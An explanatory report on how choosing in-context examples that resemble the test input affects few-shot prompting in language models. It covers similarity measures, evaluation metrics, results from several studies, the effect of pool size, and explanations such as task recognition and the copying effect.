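# How the similarity of in-context examples to the test input affects few-shot prompting in language models

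## What is a few-shot prompt, and how is the similarity of its examples measured?

Few-shot prompting is a way of giving a task to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. In the prompt, the text the model receives, the user writes a few solved examples of the task followed by a new problem. The model continues the pattern. Its weights, the numbers set in training, do not change, so nothing carries over to the next prompt. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made the technique widely known in 2020 with the model GPT-3. Results depend heavily on which examples the prompt contains, and even on their order. On some tasks, changing the order moves accuracy from below 50% to above 90%, according to *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques by Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024). Much of the research on choosing examples tests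 whether it helps to use ones that resemble the new problem.

Terms vary between papers. Schoch and Ji (2025) prefer the broader name "in-context learning" in *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, their survey of how data affects the technique, and note that some researchers use "few-shot prompting" for the same thing. The solved examples are also called demonstrations, exemplars or shots, among other names. Zero-shot prompting gives the model the task with no solved examples. Many-shot prompting uses far more examples than few-shot prompting, which Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) take to mean dozens to hundreds in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. It became practical only when models could take in very long prompts.

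### The parts of a prompt

A short few-shot prompt for sorting restaurant reviews might look like this:

```
Label each review positive or negative.

Review: Best dumplings I have had in years.
Label: positive

Review: The waiter forgot us twice.
Label: negative

Review: Lovely terrace, and the soup was superb.
Label: positive

Review: The noodles were cold.
Label:
```

The opening line is an instruction, which is optional in a few-shot prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues give a smaller prompt in which the pattern alone conveys the task. It consists of two sums with their answers spelled out as words, followed by a third sum with no answer. Three in-context examples follow the instruction, each pairing an input with its correct output. The last review is the test input. The model should continue with "negative", and a tester scores the model by comparing its continuations with the correct labels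 over many such inputs.

The three examples are chosen from a set of labelled items called the candidate pool. For the owner of a restaurant guide, this might be 1,000 reviews that people have already labelled. The pool must not contain the test inputs, because the most similar item in it would then be the test input itself, with its answer attached. Chung and colleagues therefore take their pool from the training part of each dataset and their test questions from the test part. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026), a study of whether language models can match software requirements to the design elements that fulfil them, uses 40% of its data for in-context examples, 20% for refining the prompt's wording, and 40% for the final test.

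With a pool in hand, the simplest course is to pick a few examples once and use them for every test input. Early work did this, with examples that researchers wrote by hand or drew at random, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, recount. The alternative is to choose a new set for each test input. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, state the usual procedure compactly:

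C = TopK s(x_q, x_i)

Here x_q is the test input, each x_i is an input in the pool, s is a scoring function, and C is the set of the K examples with the highest scores. When s measures similarity, this is similarity selection, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues tested on GPT-3 in 2021. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) describes a related method for smaller models, which ranks the examples of each label by their similarity to the input and samples from the top half. Song and colleagues warn that a high similarity score does not necessarily mean that an example helps the model reach the right answer.

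A fixed set of examples can be chosen by retrieval score instead of at random. In one baseline from *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), each training example takes a turn as the query, and the examples with the highest average retrieval scores become the set for every test input. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines a few examples similar to the test input with a much larger block that stays the same for every input, so that the computer can process the block once and reuse the result. An experiment that compares freshly chosen similar examples with one fixed random set changes both how similar the examples are to the test input and whether they vary from input to input.

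### Shared words

The oldest measures of similarity count the words that two texts have in common and give rare words more weight. In TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), the weight of a word in a text is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In the pool of 1,000 reviews, a word like "the" that occurs in every review has a factor of log(1), which is zero, so sharing it adds nothing to the similarity. If "cold" occurs in 50 reviews and "noodles" in 10, their factors are log(20) and log(100), or about 3.0 and 4.6 with natural logarithms. Sharing "noodles" with the test input therefore counts for more than sharing "cold".

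BM25, a formula from search engines, refines this and remains a standard baseline. For each word of the test input that also occurs in the candidate, it adds

rarity × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/A))

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the candidate, L is the candidate's length, A is the average length in the pool, and k and b are constants. The fraction does two jobs. It makes repetition pay less and less: with k at 1.5 and a candidate of average length, one occurrence gives 1, two give 1.43, and no number of repetitions gives more than 2.5. It also marks down long texts, which would otherwise collect matches simply by containing more words.

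Neither measure takes account of meaning. If the test input is "The noodles were cold", the candidate "The beers were cold" shares three of its four words but is usually praise. The candidate "My pasta arrived lukewarm" shares none and makes almost the same complaint. A plain count of shared words ranks the beer review first and gives the pasta review zero, although the pasta review has the right label. Alturayeif and colleagues report a similar error in documents for a NASA instrument, but there the language model itself, GPT-4o Mini, made it. The model wrongly linked a requirement to a design element that does not fulfil it. Both mention a ring buffer, a kind of temporary data store.

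### Closeness of embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a separate model called an encoder computes from a text or an image. Training arranges the encoder's output so that items with similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, treated as vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

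The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. Each factor in the denominator is a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a test input has the embedding (3, 4) and a candidate has (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A second candidate at (0, 5) has a dot product of 20 with the test input and a cosine of 0.80, so the first candidate ranks higher. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

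Some studies use straight-line (L2) distance, where a smaller distance means greater similarity. When every embedding has length 1, L2 distance and cosine similarity give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b). This is the case in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026), whose encoder produces unit-length vectors.

A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. Using the encoder Sentence-BERT, *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (2023) reports an average similarity of 0.32 between test inputs and random training examples, and 0.68 for the most similar examples. Random examples therefore already have some similarity to the input, and the most similar ones are usually far from an exact match. The gap between the two depends on the pool of available examples, since a small or varied pool may contain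 nothing close to a given input, so it is worth measuring before interpreting a result. *FewMMBench* (2026) does this for tasks that combine images and text, using CLIP, an encoder that handles both. On every task, the examples selected for similarity were more similar to the test inputs than the random ones.

Similarity values also can't be compared directly when studies use different encoders or embed different parts of the text. Chung and colleagues embed only the question of each example, without its worked solution and answer, while Alturayeif and colleagues embed the requirement and the design element as a single text. Both choices are reasonable, but a similarity of 0.7 in one study does not correspond to 0.7 in the other.

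Whether examples help can depend on whether they are chosen by word overlap or by embeddings. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on one kind of reasoning problem using examples from another, an unusually hard setting for any similarity measure. In one test, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was given logic puzzles with examples from a set of artificial deduction problems. It got 36.7% correct when the examples were chosen with BM25, almost 20 points below its zero-shot score, and 58.3% when they were chosen with embeddings, 2 points above zero-shot.

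### Likeness of outputs

Both kinds of measure normally compare inputs, but nearly identical inputs can need different answers. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) gives the example of coin-flip puzzles, in which the model must work out which side of a coin faces up after a series of flips. Changing a single token (a word or piece of a word) can reverse the answer.

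One can also compare the examples' outputs instead of their inputs. In the restaurant reviews, two labels either match or differ, but longer outputs require a graded score. Luo and colleagues describe a dialogue system whose outputs are structured records of the conversation, where the similarity of two examples depends on how far their records overlap. Because nobody knows the correct output of a test input when choosing its examples, output similarity is used mainly to train a retriever on labelled data or to analyse a selection afterwards. *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2024) argues that retrievers trained on a language model's successes and failures work partly because they learn to predict the output, and so find examples whose outputs resemble the test input's correct output.

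### From one example to a set

All these measures score one example at a time, but a prompt usually contains several, and their scores can be combined in different ways. If one set of examples has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to the test input, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the second set is more similar by the mean (0.5 against 0.4), but the first is more similar by the maximum (0.9 against 0.5). The maximum is the natural choice if a single close match mostly determines the model's output, as it would under the copying effect, a model's tendency to repeat the label of an example that closely resembles the test input. The mean makes more sense if the model infers the task from all the examples together.

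Studies differ in whether they summarize similarity by its maximum or its mean, and some use both. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot-control model whose in-context examples are recordings of completed tasks. They selected recordings by ranking each one on the similarity of its closest frame to the opening view of the test scene. To test whether similarity correlates with success, however, they scored each set of recordings by its mean similarity. *Exploring Demonstration Ensembling for In-context Learning* (2023), which splits the examples into groups and combines the model's predictions from each, weights each group by the mean similarity of its examples. The maximum and the mean can also correlate differently with performance. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) reports both, though it measures the similarity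 of benchmark questions to a model's training text rather than to examples in a prompt. The maximum had the higher correlation with the benchmark score in one comparison (0.26 against 0.19) and the mean did in another (0.19 against 0.14), but none of these correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of the model's answers that are correct, is a sufficient measure for many tasks, but it is misleading when the items that matter are rare. In the NASA documents used by Alturayeif and colleagues, only 45 of 1,166 possible pairs are true links, so a system that always answered "no" would be 96% accurate but find none of the links.

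Three counts give a better picture. True positives (TP) are items that the system flags correctly, false positives (FP) are items that it flags wrongly, and false negatives (FN) are items that it should have flagged and missed. Then:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 20 of 100 papers are relevant to a literature review, and a model flags 16 papers, 12 of which are relevant. The model has 12 true positives, 4 false positives and 8 false negatives. Its precision is 12/16 = 0.75 and its recall is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than the ordinary average is. For example, a system with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

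Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a system that flags more items finds more of the relevant ones but also makes more false alarms. *SESR-Eval* (2025), which tested language models on screening papers for systematic reviews, had them rate papers on a scale. As the cut-off for including a paper rose, precision increased from 0.12 to 0.50 while recall fell. Which error is worse depends on the use. If a researcher checks every paper the model includes, a false positive wastes a few minutes, but a relevant paper the model excludes may never be found. *SESR-Eval* therefore suggests aiming for a recall of at least 0.95 and accepting a precision of around 0.50.

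F1 does not reflect this difference. If the two figures in the example were swapped, so that precision was 0.60 and recall 0.75, F1 would still be 0.67. Alturayeif and colleagues rely mainly on a variant called F2, which gives recall more weight and is calculated as 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall). F2 is about 0.63 for the original figures and 0.71 for the swapped ones.

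## Do examples that resemble the test input improve results?

On classification, question answering and other tasks with short answers, similar examples usually give better results than random ones. The gain is typically a few percentage points, though it ranges from slightly below zero to more than 20. The measured gain also depends on which examples researchers compare. Comparing similar examples with random ones shows how much a user gains by searching the candidate pool. Comparing the most similar examples with the least similar shows whether the extremes differ, but not where random examples would fall between them. Sorting results by level of similarity can show whether every increase in similarity helps or only a very close match does.

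### The GPT-3 experiments

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, started from the observation that when in-context examples are chosen at random, accuracy can depend heavily on which ones are picked. They had GPT-3 label film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, using five random sets of examples. Accuracy was 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8% and 93.9% with four of the sets, but 86.9% with the other.

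"What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?" tested the model on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Each prompt included either the 10 training questions closest to the test question, with their answers, or the 10 farthest. Exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer once articles and punctuation are removed, was 46.0% with the closest examples and 31.0% with the farthest. With only 100 test questions, the true gap could be well above or below 15 points.

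They then built a selection method, KATE, which works as follows:

1. An encoder converts every input in the candidate pool to an embedding. This happens once, in advance.
2. The same encoder converts the test input to an embedding.
3. Each candidate gets a similarity score, which is either the cosine or the straight-line distance with a minus sign in front.
4. The k candidates with the highest scores become the in-context examples.
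5. The prompt lists these examples with their correct outputs, the most similar one first, and ends with the test input.
6. GPT-3 completes the prompt.

The method repeats steps 2 to 6 for every test input. It does not use GPT-3 to choose the examples, so it works with any language model.

The table compares this method with random selection. The plain encoder is RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model from 2019. The tuned encoders are versions of RoBERTa trained further on a narrower task, such as judging how similar two sentences are. The last column gives the best result from a tuned encoder.

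| Task | Test inputs | Examples per prompt | Random | Similar, plain encoder | Similar, best tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (accuracy) | 25,000 | 3 | 87.95 | 91.99 | 93.43 |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 3,600 | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| WebQuestions (exact match) | 2,000 | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 8,800 | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| ToTTo (BLEU) | 7,700 | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |

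The in-context examples for the IMDB film reviews came from SST-2, as they might for someone who has labelled data only for a related task. The four-point gain is less certain than the size of the test set suggests, because the result for random selection is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 2.74 points. A random run one standard deviation above the average would score 90.69%, higher than similarity selection scored with two of the four encoders.

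The gains on Natural Questions and WebQuestions were much larger than the variation between random runs, which was half a point or less. On TriviaQA, however, the plain encoder did worse than random selection, while an encoder with extra training on sentence similarity did three points better. The same extra training slightly lowered the results on IMDB and ToTTo, so an encoder helps most when the kind of similarity it measures suits the task.

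Some of the gain on factual questions comes from information in the examples. When asked which city Zeus was the patron god of, GPT-3 answered "Athens" with random examples and "Olympia", the reference answer, with similar ones. One of the similar examples was about the statue of Zeus at Olympia, so the word "Olympia" was already in the prompt. Other examples clarified what kind of answer was expected. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 named the Library of Congress with random examples and Melvil Dewey with similar ones, which were about the origins of other things.

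The ToTTo task is to describe selected cells of a table in a sentence. BLEU measures how many short word sequences that sentence shares with a human-written one. With random examples, GPT-3's output described a basketball player's scoring average and then added a made-up senior year at the University of Texas. With examples similar to the test input, the output gave his points, rebounds and assists correctly.

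The order of the examples mattered little here. On Natural Questions, the original order scored 41.6%. The reverse order, which put the most similar example next to the test input, scored 42.8%, and three random orders fell in between. On the other two question sets, the original order was slightly better.

### Similar against random examples in later models

*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina et al., 2023) tested 15 models with up to 30 billion parameters on 24 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 16 examples in each prompt. Choosing examples similar to the test input gave the best average results. On the classification tasks, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and similar examples, had a higher average than GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters and random examples.

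The random examples in that comparison stayed the same for every test input while the similar ones changed, so the gain may come partly from variety. The ranking also depended on the measure. For three of the models on the classification tasks, similarity selection came first by F1 but second by accuracy, behind a fixed set of examples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Accuracy can hide errors on rare labels, so part of the benefit was probably better performance on those labels.

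Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on newer models in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*. They gave eight examples to six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the six datasets contain multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, school science, law and medicine. The other two use pairs of texts. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI, whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from choosing examples with embeddings rather than at random.

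| Dataset | Candidate pool | Test inputs | Average gain | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 1,221 | 1.6 | −0.3 to 3.4 |
| SciQ | 11,679 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.5 to 7.3 |
| Law | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4.3 | 1.1 to 8.8 |
| MedMCQA | 120,765 | 2,816 | 4.9 | 2.3 to 8.7 |
| QNLI | 104,743 | 5,463 | 7.7 | 3.6 to 14.2 |
| MNLI | 392,702 | 9,815 | 15.9 | 3.0 to 23.5 |

Choosing similar examples with embeddings beat random selection in 35 of the 36 comparisons, with an average gain of 6.3 points. BM25 also beat random selection in 35 cases, but by only 3.0 points on average. These results are fairly trustworthy because Kweon and colleagues were promoting their own method and used these two as baselines, so they had no reason to exaggerate either one's gains. They also tested three commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with five examples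 on three of the datasets. Embeddings beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 7.3 points.

The gain didn't shrink as the open models got larger. It averaged 4.3 points for the smallest Qwen model and 7.8 for the largest. But it was small when models had little room to improve. On SciQ, three models scored 92% or more with random examples, and each gained less than a point. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which would probably have less room to improve on the same questions.

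Much of the 20-point gain on MNLI may reflect a weak baseline. In the test by Kweon and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.4% with eight random examples and 66.3% with eight similar ones. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related Llama model of the same size on the same task, using a different prompt and three examples, one for each label. That model scored 66.9% with random examples and 65.6% with examples chosen by BM25. Similarity selection therefore raised the first model to about the level the second reached with random examples.

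Across five classification datasets, Wang and colleagues measured an average score of 73.3% with random examples and 74.8% with BM25. The largest gain, 5.7 points, was in grading film reviews on a five-step scale. On SST-2, where the model already scored 95%, BM25 made no real difference. Their prompts always had one example per label, which limits how much similarity can help. A retriever without this constraint can fill the prompt with examples of the most likely label, but here it could only pick the closest example of each label.

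The number of examples in the prompt matters too. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) used language models to detect illicit promotion, such as advertisements for drugs or forged documents, in search results and Twitter posts. It compared methods of selecting examples on Mistral 7B, an open model, using F1 scores. One task was to separate illicit texts from harmless ones, with a pool of 4,480 texts and 1,120 test inputs. The other was to sort texts into 13 categories, with a pool of 5,200 texts and 1,300 test inputs.

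Choosing examples with BM25 or embeddings beat choosing them at random at almost every number of examples, and embeddings generally did as well as BM25 or slightly better. On the two-way task, the advantage over random selection was largest with eight examples or fewer and began to narrow at about 32. On the 13-way task, it remained substantial even in the longest prompts. Wu and colleagues plot these results but do not state the size of the gains.

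Part of the difference between the two tasks arises because random examples are more likely to miss the test input's category when there are more categories. The 13 categories are equally common, so there is a 53% chance that eight random examples include none from the test input's category. The chance falls to 8% with 32 examples and to under 1% with 64. With only two labels, eight random examples almost always include both. Missing categories can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage of similar examples persisted in prompts long enough to cover nearly all the categories. Liu and colleagues also found that similar examples did better than random ones on Natural Questions, which has no fixed list of labels, at every prompt length they tried, from 5 to 64 examples.

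Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking*, write that similar dialogues worked better as examples than other choices, but they report no score for random selection, so the gain can't be compared with those in other studies. They had models keep a running record of what a user has asked for, such as the destination and departure time of a taxi. They tested OLMo 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B on 7,372 turns of conversation, with examples from a pool of 56,778.

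They did measure how the text that the encoder compares affects results. With ten examples, embedding only the user's side of the conversation gave OLMo a precision of 69.9% and a recall of 80.6%. Embedding both sides gave 67.8% and 78.3%. This choice, which papers often describe in a single line, can therefore change precision and recall by about two points, roughly as much as similarity selection gained on CommonsenseQA.

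### The most similar against the least similar

Margatina and colleagues also built prompts from the examples least similar to each test input. These performed much worse than prompts built from the most similar examples, especially in classification, and the pattern held across model sizes. Because both kinds of prompt use different examples for each test input, unlike a fixed set, the gap is good evidence that similarity itself affects the results.

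Comparing the nearest examples with the farthest is a poor guide to how much a user would gain from choosing similar ones, since nobody deliberately chooses the least suitable examples. The farthest examples may also do harm for other reasons, such as being unusually long or garbled. The 100-question test on GPT-3 also included no random examples. On the full set of questions, random selection scored 28.6%, slightly less than the 31.0% for the farthest examples on the 100 questions. These figures are not directly comparable, because the questions and the number of examples differed, but they leave open the possibility that the farthest examples were no worse than random ones.

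Wu and colleagues tested a milder and more realistic version of this contrast, in which a new kind of illicit promotion appears and the pool contains no examples of it. They gave Mistral 7B 64 examples, half harmless and half illicit. The illicit examples either included some from the category being tested or came entirely from other categories. Leaving out the matching examples lowered accuracy by less than 6 points for seven of the 12 illicit categories, and did not lower it at all for one of those seven, hacking services. For the other five categories, accuracy fell by 13 to 29 points. On surrogacy advertisements, for example, it fell from 98.8% to 76.4%.

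Examples from the same category therefore mattered most when the category had little in common with the others. Drug advertisements resemble other illicit advertisements closely enough that the model needed almost no help with them. On problems that need several steps of reasoning, similar examples can mislead the model. Chung and colleagues describe a geometry question that closely matches an example in the pool but requires a different method, and the model wrongly applies the example's method.

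### Do results rise steadily with similarity?

There is less evidence that results improve steadily with similarity than that similar examples work better than random ones. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) grouped test inputs by the similarity of their closest in-context example: low (below 0.33), medium and high (above 0.67). They tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian, with five examples in each test prompt.

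They were mainly interested in fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a particular task, and they found that it changed how similarity affected quality. Models fine-tuned on prompts with similar examples translated better as similarity rose, while models fine-tuned on prompts with random examples did about equally well at every level of similarity. A model doesn't learn to use examples if the ones it sees in training are never useful. When a close match was available, the original models did better than versions fine-tuned without in-context examples, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had weakened their ability to use the match.

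Results for the high-similarity group need careful interpretation because some of its prompts include a paraphrase of the test input with the correct translation, which the model can reuse. Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case by hiding an exact copy of the test input, with its label, among random examples. Three of the four models were still almost perfect with 128 examples in the prompt, but the fourth, Qwen 2.5, became less accurate as the number of random examples grew.

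Performance can also rise with similarity when the examples don't help. Test inputs with close matches in the pool tend to be ordinary, and ordinary inputs may be easier whatever the prompt contains. One way to account for this is to measure the gain over a baseline at each level of similarity. Tejaswi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *RARe*, with models that search for documents instead of writing answers. They fine-tuned a search model to read five similar queries, each with a relevant document, before the query itself. On two collections of medical and scientific texts, it improved on the original model by more than 10% when the closest example was very similar. A version fine-tuned without examples improved less as similarity rose, so easy queries don't explain the whole effect. Similarity made less difference on two other collections, of debate arguments and financial questions.

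Another remedy is to keep the test inputs the same and vary the examples, as Li and colleagues did with their robot-control model. For each of seven tasks, they drew 60 sets of five recordings and measured how similar each set was, on average, to the test scenes and how often the robot succeeded with it. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from −0.14 to 0.33 and averaged 0.10. They estimated each success rate from only 10 attempts, and chance could account for 73% to 100% of the variation between sets, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relation.

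### The size of the candidate pool

Similarity selection can only find what the pool contains. Suppose that one in every 1,000 possible inputs would be a close match for a given test input. The chance that a pool of N randomly collected examples includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

This is about 10% for a pool of 100, 63% for a pool of 1,000 and over 99% for a pool of 5,000. Adding examples to the pool can raise the similarity of the best match but never lower it.

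Selecting by similarity requires a larger pool when the prompt contains many examples, because more of them come from further down the ranking. Choosing 64 examples from a pool of 1,000 means taking the top 6.4%, while choosing them from 70,000 means taking the top 0.09%. If the pool is no larger than the prompt, similarity selection and random selection use the same examples and can differ only in their order.

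Liu and colleagues found that the advantage of similar examples over random ones grew with the size of the pool they were chosen from. They tested GPT-3 on Natural Questions with 64 examples in each prompt and six pool sizes from 1,000 to 70,000 questions. GPT-3 did better with similar examples as the pool grew, whichever of two encoders chose them. Random selection gave about the same result at every pool size, since a random example from a large pool is no closer to the test input, on average, than one from a small pool.

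Malu and colleagues studied a task of turning questions into database queries. Their pool of examples was so small that, for many inputs, choosing similar examples was almost the same as choosing at random. A study with a small pool may therefore find no benefit from similar examples, even when they would help, because the pool contains none.

The datasets used by Kweon and colleagues fit this pattern, since the three with pools of more than 100,000 examples had the largest average gains. This is weak evidence by itself, because the datasets also differ in subject and type of question. The experiment on Natural Questions is stronger evidence because only the pool changed.

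The number of examples is also an imperfect measure of a pool's usefulness. Hegde and colleagues used 56,778 turns from 6,438 conversations, and each turn includes everything said earlier in its conversation. The closest matches to a test input can therefore be successive turns of one conversation, which give the model little more information than one of those turns would. How well the pool covers the test inputs matters too. On ToTTo, similar examples raised GPT-3's BLEU score by 16.6 points for tables that shared many column headings with the pool, and by 7.3 points for tables that shared none.

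## Why would a similar example help?

There are two main explanations for why solved examples help a language model. In task recognition, the model uses the examples only to identify which of the many tasks it learned in training it faces, and then answers from that earlier learning. In learning from neighbours, the model relies on the labels of the examples most similar to the test input.

If examples only show the model which task to do, any typical set should work, so similarity should matter little and a few wrong labels should do little harm. If the model instead bases its answer on the examples most similar to the test input, similarity and correct labels should both matter a great deal. The gains from similar examples seem to support the second explanation. But a close match may also make the task easier to recognise, so these gains aren't conclusive, and tests that change the labels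 are more informative.

### Task recognition

The best-known evidence for task recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using prompts with 16 randomly chosen examples. When they replaced the examples' correct labels with random ones, scores usually fell by 5 points or less. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

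Random labels are sometimes right by chance (half the time when there are two possible labels), so Min and colleagues also tested nine of the datasets with every label wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of having examples. In classification, its performance dropped by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no examples.

Other changes to the examples did more harm. Replacing their inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Examples therefore need the right kind of text and the right set of labels. This is a weak form of similarity. For a task on restaurant reviews, restaurant reviews make better examples than news reports, but no particular review has to resemble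 the test input.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated task recognition from task learning, the ability to learn a link between inputs and labels that the model did not see in training. One way to test task learning is to replace meaningful labels with arbitrary words, so the model has to learn what they stand for from the examples. In three families of models, task recognition alone gave reasonable results but did not improve with model size or the number of examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and improved with more examples. A model could learn a task from the examples most similar to the test input, but it could also infer a general rule from all the examples together.

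Familiar labels can be hard to override. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* randomized the labels, whereas *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) consistently reversed them, labeling positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Small language models did not adopt the reversed meanings.

### A similarity-weighted vote

A simple way to picture learning from neighbours is a vote in which each example counts towards its own label, and closer examples count more. Suppose an example with similarity s to the test input has weight exp(s/t), where t, often called the temperature, sets how strongly the vote favours the closest examples. The table shows such a vote among three labelled reviews.

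| Label | Similarity to the test input | Weight at t = 0.1 | Weight at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 8,103 | 2.46 |
| Negative | 0.4 | 54.6 | 1.49 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 20.1 | 1.35 |
| Positive label's share of the total | | 99% | 46% |

At t = 0.1, the closest review almost entirely determines the result. At t = 1, the two distant reviews together outweigh it, and the positive label loses. The result changes at about t = 0.8. So whether one close match can determine the answer depends on both how close it is and how sharply the weights rise with similarity.

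This models the behaviour, not the network's internal workings. A language model could produce answers that look like the result of a vote without calculating these similarities or counting labels. Researchers find the comparison attractive partly because the weights have the same form as those in attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a prompt. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) derives a related formula, in which the prediction is a sum of the examples' labels, each weighted by how closely the example matches the test input.

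However, a vote can't explain the results with random labels. When the labels are random, the vote is too, and accuracy should fall to chance. The models Min and colleagues tested stayed well above chance, so they must have taken most of their answers from what they learned in training.

Theory offers another reason for similarity to help, which involves no copying of labels. Tang, Peng and Huang (2025), in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, studied a method that uses a language model's embeddings of the examples to estimate how inputs relate to labels, and then applies the estimate to the test input. When the embeddings contain all the information that the task requires and the examples cover it fully, the expected squared error is at most

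(K/n) × m × u

Here K is the length of the embeddings, n is the number of examples, and u reflects how uncertain the labels are. The factor m measures the mismatch between the examples and the test input. It is 1 when they match perfectly and larger otherwise. If m rises from 1 to 4, the method needs four times as many examples to guarantee the same maximum error. If the examples leave out something that the test input depends on, the bound gains an extra term, because the method can't learn it from them. The result applies to this method, not to ordinary few-shot prompting, and it gives an upper limit on the error rather than a prediction of it.

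### The copying effect

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-label test with similar examples. On three sets of product and business reviews, GPT-J did about as well with random labels as with correct ones when the examples were chosen at random. When the examples were the nearest ones in the candidate pool, it did much worse with random labels than with correct ones. Lyu and colleagues attributed this to what they named the copying effect.

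They illustrate it with a review that calls a media player cool but not worth its price. One of the three examples in the prompt reads "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "great" when this example was labeled "great" and "terrible" when it was labeled "terrible". The illustration is weaker than it looks because changing that label also changed the majority label among the three examples, so a model that simply counted labels would have given the same answers.

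In a stronger test, the prompt included an exact copy of the test input. The table shows how often two models gave the label attached to the copy.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The results with a wrong label are the important ones, because a good model often gives the correct label anyway. With ordinary random examples, GPT-J labelled 84.4% of these reviews correctly, so it gave the wrong label about 16% of the time. Including a mislabelled copy of the test review in the prompt raised this to 74%.

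The scoring method may have exaggerated the effect. Lyu and colleagues took the model's answer to be the label that made the review's text most likely, rather than the label that was most likely after the review. When the prompt already contains that exact text next to a label, the text becomes much easier to predict after the same label. Exact copies of the test input are also rare in practice.

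Even so, weakening the effect improved results. Lyu and colleagues wanted to prompt models without any labelled data, so they retrieved sentences similar to the test input from a large text collection and gave them random labels. On six datasets, GPT-J averaged 58.5% with these sentences, less than the 61.0% it scored with no examples. They then used the sentences next to the retrieved ones, which covered similar subjects but resembled the test input less, and replaced the labels with synonyms. The average rose to 65.8%, close to the 67.9% it reached with random examples and correct labels.

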